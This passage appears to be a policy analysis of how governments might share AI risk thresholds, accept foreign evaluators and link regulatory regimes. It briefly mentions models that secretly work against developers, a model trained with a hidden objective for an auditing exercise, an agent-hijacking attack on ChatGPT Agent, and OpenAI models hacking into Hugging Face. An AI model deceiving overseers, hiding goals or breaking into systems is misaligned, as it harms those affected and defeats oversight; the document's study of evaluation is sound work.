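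Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a future floor would require. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and the floor would apply if the model at least doubled the overall chance of success. Most of the improvement would have to come at the stages that now depend on materials or hands-on skill, because models already help a lot with planning and further help there would matter less.

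The formula doesn't fully support that last condition. If an attacker has a 40% chance of planning an attack correctly and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, the overall chance is 0.4%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the overall chance to 0.8%, and so does a model that raises the second to 2%. The condition makes more sense if regulators care about the absolute increase, which is only 0.4 percentage points. Before they could share a threshold, regulators would have to decide whether it applies to the relative or the absolute increase.

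Setting shared risk thresholds requires different work for biology and cyberattacks. The three companies already word the lower biological threshold fairly similarly, but nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. For cyberattacks, a usable test exists, but the companies disagree about what should trigger action.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Anterola and colleagues' third floor concerns AI that does AI research. They do not try to estimate the harm, because faster progress could worsen almost every other risk. The floor applies if AI speeds up progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

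These numbers come from the companies' own thresholds. At Anthropic's threshold, the rate of progress doubles, so a year at that rate adds one extra year's worth of progress. At OpenAI's, the rate is five times as fast, so *m* months add 4 × *m*/12 extra years' worth. The two amounts are equal when *m* is 3. Treating the thresholds as equivalent therefore assumes that both companies start from the same trend and that OpenAI's "several months" means three.

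They then test the floor on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 in the earlier trend. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, more than double the earlier rate but well below the floor.

The two thresholds are equal only over that first year. A company that doubled its rate of progress for three years would gain three extra years of progress without ever triggering the fivefold rule. The floor also uses only the scores of finished models. Anthropic's threshold covers progress that the company observes or expects, which is how the company could meet it in November before any model had. A regulator that wanted time to prepare would prefer Anthropic's version, but it would have to trust the company's forecast.

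Interest in such thresholds is growing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal limits on AI systems that develop more capable successors and for measures to control the pace of development. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common standards requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

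Perplexity would give regulators a single number for general ability, but different regimes could not yet use it to set a shared threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI has also not proposed a value for the first threshold.

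### Sharing a capability threshold without sharing a risk threshold

Suppose the EU would tolerate $1 billion a year in expected harm from AI-assisted hacking, and South Korea would tolerate $5 billion (both figures are invented). They cannot share a risk threshold unless one of them changes how much harm it will tolerate. They might still share a capability threshold, such as a model's first complete attack in the simulation.

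The main argument for sharing a threshold is that both regulators can check whether a model has completed the attack, even if they disagree about acceptable harm. Each could then decide which safeguards to require. The developer would run one test and know in advance when both regulators would want to hear from it. Anterola and colleagues intend their floor to work this way. Crossing it would lead to stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny, but would not by itself decide whether the company could release the model.

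The argument against sharing capability thresholds is that they already reflect judgements about acceptable risk. Suppose that every ten percentage points of success in the simulation added $1 billion a year in expected harm (also an invented figure). Under Koessler's method, the EU would set its threshold at 10% and South Korea at 50%. A compromise at 30% would be too high for the EU and too low for South Korea. Two countries that tolerated the same harm could also need different thresholds if hospitals in one ran older software that was easier to attack.

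How much this matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to notify the regulator and do a fuller assessment, South Korea loses little by requiring these steps early, and it could share the EU's 10% threshold. If the developer has to stop selling the model, South Korea would have good reason to refuse that threshold.

The EU and South Korea could also share a scale with marks at 10%, 30% and 50%. They would use the same simulation, computing budget and number of attempts, and publish results against that scale. The EU would act at 10% and South Korea at 50%. They could also agree that every country must act by 50% but may act sooner. South Korea would give up nothing by joining. The EU would gain some protection against South Korea later weakening its rules to attract developers, but no immediate improvement in South Korean safeguards.

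A common risk threshold would be worth having for harms that easily cross borders. A criminal can use a model sold under South Korea's looser rules to attack a hospital in Lyon, so the EU might reasonably want a shared threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Two regulators that both set a limit of $1 billion could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they used different estimates of the risk. Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of the same success rate differ by a factor of seven, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. For cyberattacks, regulators would do better to agree first on a capability scale, since a common test already exists. For biological weapons,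 they could agree for now on how to act when nobody can rule out that a model is dangerous.

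## Accepting another country's auditors and evaluators

The EU and South Korea could disagree about how much hacking ability is too much and still rely on the same people to measure it. A team from Seoul could test the San Francisco company's model against the Code and report to the AI Office without considering Korean law. The AI Office would have to trust the team's skill and honesty, but it would not have to decide whether South Korea's rules protect people as well as the EU's. Governments already accept foreign assessors on these terms for many ordinary products.

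### How regulators come to trust a foreign laboratory

A toymaker in Busan that exports to Europe can ask a Korean laboratory to check its paint for lead, using the European method and limit. European officials cannot visit every such laboratory, so they rely on accreditation, in which an authorised body confirms that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a particular kind of work. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in paint is not thereby accredited to test brakes. For laboratories, accreditors use the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which requires trained staff, calibrated equipment, validated methods and estimates of uncertainty. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021, covers auditors who certify companies' management systems.

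Many laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends them identical samples without revealing the correct result, and a laboratory whose result is far off has to find out why.

Accreditors also check each other, under arrangements set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Experts from other countries visit each accreditor and watch it at work. Accreditors that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equally reliable. ILAC's arrangement covers laboratories and inspectors, while IAF's covers bodies that certify products and management systems. Neither arrangement obliges a regulator to accept a foreign result, but Article 6.1.1 of the WTO's TBT Agreement requires governments to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence.

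An approved assessor can still check the wrong things. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, and its certificate was valid across the EU. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The EU Court of Justice later ruled that assessors had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants themselves. An auditor who reviews only a frontier developer's procedures could miss a dangerous model in much the same way.

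### What AI laws and pledges provide

Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign assessors, but not for frontier models. It lets a body from outside the EU act as a "notified body", the Act's term for an officially approved assessor, if the EU has an agreement with that body's country. The body must meet Article 31's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. These requirements include competent staff, confidentiality, and independence from the provider and its competitors.

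Notified bodies assess only some high-risk systems, including certain biometric systems and AI in some regulated products. A company that sells hiring software checks its own compliance. The safety duties for frontier models in Article 55 don't involve notified bodies, so even if the EU and South Korea signed an agreement, a Korean institute could not use Article 39 to get its tests of the San Francisco company's model accepted.

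Canada is a likely early candidate for an agreement. According to Mondaq, Canada and the EU promised in a 2025 memorandum to explore ways to make it easier to recognise each other's conformity assessments for high-risk systems. The memorandum gives Canadian assessors no rights yet, but the two sides' 2016 trade agreement already lets approved Canadian bodies assess products such as toys and machinery against European rules. Canadian assessors could also apply the AI Act's rules, even though Canada has no counterpart to the Act and its AI minister says he does not want to over-regulate.

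For frontier models, the Code is more open to foreign evaluators than Article 39, though less formal. Under the Code, external evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing, experience evaluating models and good information security, and they should protect confidential information. These criteria don't depend on nationality, so a developer could hire a team from London or Seoul. But the developer decides whether the team is qualified, and no official accredits it beforehand.

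A foreign firm could probably meet the Illinois conditions for auditors, which are mainly about financial independence. But it would be auditing an AI company's procedures, which requires different skills from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't specify whether it means auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with "external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI refers to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before the standards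 they need are settled. The Accord is also non-binding, so it gives foreign regulators no reason to accept the results.

### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have meanwhile negotiated their own terms with assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

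| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what staff say |
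| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and their transcripts | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Models and training runs | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

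According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who assesses them, which worries outside experts. Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for extra access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

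Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks, but the comparison is too favorable to Anthropic because banks do not choose their examiners.

The biggest practical difference between the two companies may be how freely employees can talk to the outside assessors. Outside the excluded subjects, Anthropic's employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo can suggest people to interview, but the company selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, and none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An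 engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about an ignored warning would probably have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain such limits as essential. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale still think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

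OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has set standards for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its terms have loosened in one respect since June, when its communications and legal team had to approve the published account of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

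Anthropic's terms can also be more restrictive in practice than in the announcement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. The same assessor may work under different terms at the same company next time, so a regulator has to read the terms of each assessment.

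### One team, two reports

Suppose that in 2028 the San Francisco company wants a single assessment to satisfy both the AI Office and Illinois. Much of the fieldwork would overlap. For either, the assessor would need to see the company's tests for biological weapons risks, interview the people who ran them and find out who approved the release.

The conclusions would differ, because the AI Office has to judge the remaining risk, while Illinois has to judge whether the company followed its own procedures. One team could still do the fieldwork once and write two reports, each addressing one regulator's requirements. OpenAI's current pilots would help much more with the AI Office's assessment than with an Illinois audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is roughly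 what an Illinois auditor has to determine.

The team would also have to be independent enough to satisfy the stricter regulator. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and computing credit. Accenture would be harder to accept, because Anthropic pays it to provide evaluators and it also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Illinois has to allow developers to pay their auditors, but it might well consider Accenture's relationship with Anthropic a prohibited financial tie.

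*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Two regulators could go further by jointly choosing the assessor and paying it from a fund that all large developers contribute to. The developer would then have no say over the assessor's next contract.

### Evidence that the second regulator cannot see

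A regulator that relied on the published version of METR's November assessment would have to accept its conclusions without most of the key evidence. Governments could avoid this by requiring developers to let assessors send regulators the full report in confidence. Transluce's agreement has a similar arrangement, under which its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Adding the AI Office and the Illinois authorities as recipients would take only a small change to the text, but the developer would worry about leaks from each extra office.

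*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication until the repair is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is no reason to keep regulators waiting. Assessors could send them the finding at once.

Restrictions on publication can also affect one regulator more than another. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This might matter little to the AI Office, since the AI Act covers models on the European market, but the American state laws also address risks from internal use.

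Government secrets are harder to share than company secrets. A good test of whether a model can help with a nuclear or chemical weapon may draw on classified facts, and a US security clearance does not by itself give anyone access to British or French secrets. Government institutes would probably have to run those tests themselves and share only the results with other regulators. The San Francisco company's private assessor could cover everything else.

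### Too few assessors to go round

The best practical argument for accepting foreign assessors is that few countries have enough of their own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. One organisation, METR, works inside two leading developers, partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR applied the same process to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

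Even METR is short of time. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

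Regulators that share scarce assessors also share the assessors' mistakes. Suppose that any competent team has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of missing a serious flaw. If the AI Office and Illinois hired different teams whose errors were independent, the chance that both teams missed it would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% for a single shared team. In practice, a second team would reduce the chance by less than this, because the two teams would use similar methods and might face the same limits on access. A sensible compromise would be to share one team for most of the work and bring in a second for the risks that could kill the most people.

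Confidentiality is another worry when assessors work for several developers. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other firms, and that it keeps METR's embedded team separate from the rest of the organisation. If METR had to separate a new team for every company, its experts would be spread even more thinly.

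### How to tell a competent evaluator

What an assessor finds depends heavily on skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. A less persistent team might have reported in good faith that the flaws were harmless.

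Regulators have no agreed standard for identifying the better team in advance. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, so it covers auditors of management systems. ISO/IEC 17025 would help with record-keeping and measurement uncertainty, but an accreditor would still need someone who can judge whether a method for catching a deceptive model works.

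The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says that AEF-1 requires evaluators to have a public policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. That record should help a foreign regulator see how free the assessors were, though good working conditions do not prove that a team is skilled.

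Regulators could adopt proficiency testing, which laboratories already use. A developer would plant a known flaw in a model, and several teams would look for it without knowing what it was. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a similar exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three of the four teams found the aim. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Accreditation for frontier evaluators would therefore have to specify the access they need as well as their skills. Otherwise, a capable team might give a clean report on a model it could not properly inspect.

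## The institutions that try to link national regimes

Several organisations try to connect national AI rules, and governments and companies proposed more during 2026. Some of these bodies have governments as members, and others have companies. How useful each could be depends on whether it can set test methods and thresholds, decide or review whether two regimes are equivalent, and act when a member falls short. If the European AI Office refused to rely on a Korean institute's hacking test, neither the institute nor the developer could ask an international body to review the decision.

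### Organisations that already exist

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it, shifted its mandate towards the science of measuring AI, and made the United Kingdom its coordinator.

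FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute earlier that year. The administration probably found it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety.

The Network can recommend test methods, as it did in its July 2026 guidance. It doesn't set thresholds or judge whether its members' laws are equivalent. Members face no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

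Most members of the Network are testing institutes with little authority over developers, even at home. Britain's, for example, could not make Anthropic share its latest model in September. The European AI Office is an exception because it is part of the European Commission, which can fine developers. The Network's methods are therefore most likely to gain legal weight through the EU, where signatories of the Code already have to consider the Network's guidance when they identify risks.

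The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Officials in different countries can then read the same account of a company's procedures. But a company can report that it tests for biological risks without using a particular test or reaching a particular score. The OECD doesn't verify the answers or penalise companies that stop reporting.

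Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and other large developers joined later. It publishes advice on testing and safeguards, and its members exchange information about threats. Its advice draws on the experience of engineers who build frontier models, but the Forum has no authority to set a threshold for regulators or to decide whether one country's rules match another's.

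### Two declarations with different signatories

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

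The signatories want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

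Such an institution could do more than any of the existing organisations. However, the Call does not create an agency, specify the thresholds or set up a mandatory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026), so governments would have to negotiate all three.

Governments that disagree about acceptable risk might still agree to meet early when a model crosses a threshold, because a meeting is a mild consequence. They would have to decide how much proof to require and who declares that the threshold has been crossed. OpenAI took weeks to classify the cyberattack abilities of its Astra model, and governments would have depended on the company to tell them whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

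Seven weeks after the Call, on 9 November, political leaders and companies signed a more detailed text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Germany and the EU, which had signed the Call, are not on the Paris list either.

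The Paris signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They think the Network could help make test results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and the results of stress tests. If they follow through, the AI Office could look up how a British team set up a test before deciding whether to rely on it.

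The declaration doesn't mention thresholds, and it lets each country decide which standards are equivalent. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A national authority could therefore recognise a foreign standard, but no other body would review its choice. The commitment is also weaker in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, because no federal authority has set binding safety standards for frontier models.

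The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Common classifications could settle how to treat cases such as stolen model weights, which developers must report under the Code but usually not under the American state laws. But neither the EU nor any American state has signed the declaration. It also sets no deadlines and assigns nobody to check whether signatories keep their promises.

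### What Canada and Britain propose

Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G7 ministers in September. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they work as intended.

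A board that tested individual AI models would go beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't inspect individual banks and cannot force its members to follow its recommendations. It would need specialist staff, secure computers, and access that developers now give to only a few institutes. A board closer to the Financial Stability Board could review how well each country supervises its developers and publish the results. Such reviews would help governments judge whether their regimes are equivalent, but Solomon has emphasised testing the models themselves.

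Solomon said on 3 December that the board had become more urgent, but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would definitely be set up, according to Global News (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that in Europe, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have asked EU leaders to back the board (Uuk, 2026).

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026: humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage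 the risks; and AI should benefit the public.

These principles don't specify test methods or thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute is expected to propose international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and those standards could begin to specify the test methods.

Burnham has not made clear how similar national rules would have to be. At the UN in September, the prime minister promised "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he also praised the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to implement. A single set of standards would be harmonisation, but if each country implemented shared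 principles in its own way, regulators would still have to decide whether the resulting laws were equivalent, as they did with derivatives after 2008.

The compact's legal form is also undecided. Few people know what Burnham has in mind, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions suggested something close to a coalition of the willing. That might be quicker than getting every G20 member to agree, but if the United States and China stayed out, it would lack the governments with the most direct power over the leading developers. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the November 2027 summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026).

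### China's treaty organisation

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is further along because it already has a treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of them belonged to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

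Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined the treaty article by article. Under Article 3, WAICO is to align its members' governance rules and technical standards and promote interoperability, so it could develop common test methods. Its listed functions do not include setting thresholds, judging equivalence or penalising members.

WAICO's Council has to seek consensus. If it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, so 18 members, less than half the total, could adopt a common standard if nobody abstained. The treaty can enter into force after three ratifications, in which case two governments could take decisions until others joined. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

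China was the first to ratify the World AI Cooperation Agreement, and preparations for full operation were still under way on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia has since accepted the treaty. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the treaty takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so the treaty may not yet be in force. China's stated priority is to help developing countries build and use AI, so common safety tests for frontier models may have to wait.

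In October, China invited the European Commission to join an AI alliance, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Magliveras doubts that the EU will ever join, because it already has its own binding rules. China has binding rules too, so such rules cannot be the only obstacle. The EU might reasonably be more concerned about joining an organisation that China designed and hosts.

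| | Network | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | No | No | No |
| China | No | No | No | Founding member |
| European Union | Member | Signed | No | Invited |
| United Kingdom | Member and coordinator | No | Signed | No |
| France | Member | No | Signed | No |
| Japan | Member | No | Signed | No |
| Canada | Member | Signed | Signed | No |
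| Kenya | Member | Signed | No | Founding member |

Unlike any of these four groups, the G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a strong reason for Britain to use it.

### An American standards body, with or without the government

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants the United States to take the lead. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes his proposal for a standards body under federal oversight, which could resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The body would write the assessment methods and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for national-security risks. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier.

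Developers would share new models with the body 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before being sold in the United States. Most developers would take this seriously, because few can afford to lose their American customers. But a Chinese developer that doesn't sell there could ignore the assessment, and a model that failed could still be sold in other countries.

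Hassabis hopes that the American framework will lead to shared international standards. For regulators elsewhere, much would depend on whether the American body accepted tests by other countries' institutes. If it didn't, a developer whose model had passed a British test for a particular danger would have to have it tested again for the same danger in the United States.

The leading companies have started planning a similar body without the government. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.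 It does not appear to have launched by early December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first tried to set up a framework with the government. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

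The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. These would serve as a common capability threshold, although a model that crossed it might only have to be tested. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

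Accreditation could help foreign regulators, who have no agreed way to tell which evaluators are competent. But they might hesitate to trust auditors accredited by an organisation that the audited companies created. Meta and many developers of open models are also expected to be outside the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worry that the Authority could become a barrier to competitors.

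American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under a federal agency's supervision. The companies' plan is weaker because, without a similar law, a developer that disliked the Authority's standards could leave.

### The American objection and the replies to it

At a UN dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. President Trump repeated the message against regulation at the General Assembly in September, and he has claimed that a conspiracy is behind the growing calls for it.

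The concern about slowing research is more serious than the claim about a conspiracy. Nobody yet knows where many thresholds should be, and a bad one would be hard to change once dozens of governments had agreed to it. This concern is a weaker objection to shared test methods, which the Trump administration seems to accept. The United States has stayed in the Network, and its institute helps shape the Network's guidance. In September, the United States also announced a dialogue on AI with China.

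Solomon, the Canadian minister, answered calls for less regulation by saying that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", according to Narcity. This leaves room for a compromise, since American officials might accept much of that if each country still decided what to do with the results.

The EU wants a broader pact and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. That risk is a good reason for governments to warn one another quickly, but they could do so without adopting the same thresholds.

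The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November has raised hopes in Brussels. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to discuss global governance with Congress, but expects it to take time. Congress could pass a law making American rules more like European ones, but the US president could veto it, and Congress cannot negotiate a treaty by itself.

The EU made a binding commitment when it ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. But the convention lets each country choose how to implement it and sets no common test or threshold for frontier models.

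### Nobody reviews equivalence

| Institution or plan | Position in December 2026 | Test methods | Thresholds | Equivalence | Action when a member falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Operating | Recommends them | No | No | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Operating | Publishes companies' accounts of theirs | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Recommends them | No | No | No power over governments |
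| Call for Control | Signed; institution only proposed | Institution would set standards | States would meet when models cross them | Not mentioned | Verification, but no stated penalty |
| Paris Declaration | Signed; no enforcement body | Signatories promise common ones | No | Left to national authorities | No |
| Technology stability board | Proposed | Would test models | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
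| Manchester Compact | Proposed | British proposals expected | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| WAICO | Treaty signed; not fully operating | Could align standards | No stated role | No stated role | No stated penalty |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed | Would set them | Would set a test to pass | Not part of the plan | Could keep a model off the American market |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Would set standards for testing | Would decide which models need evaluation | Not part of the plan | Undecided |

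Setting common test methods is the only one of the four functions that any international organisation already performs, and the Network's guidance covers only some kinds of test. Nobody sets capability thresholds that apply across regimes. National and state regulators can penalise a developer, but no international body can act against a government that allows a dangerous model to be released.

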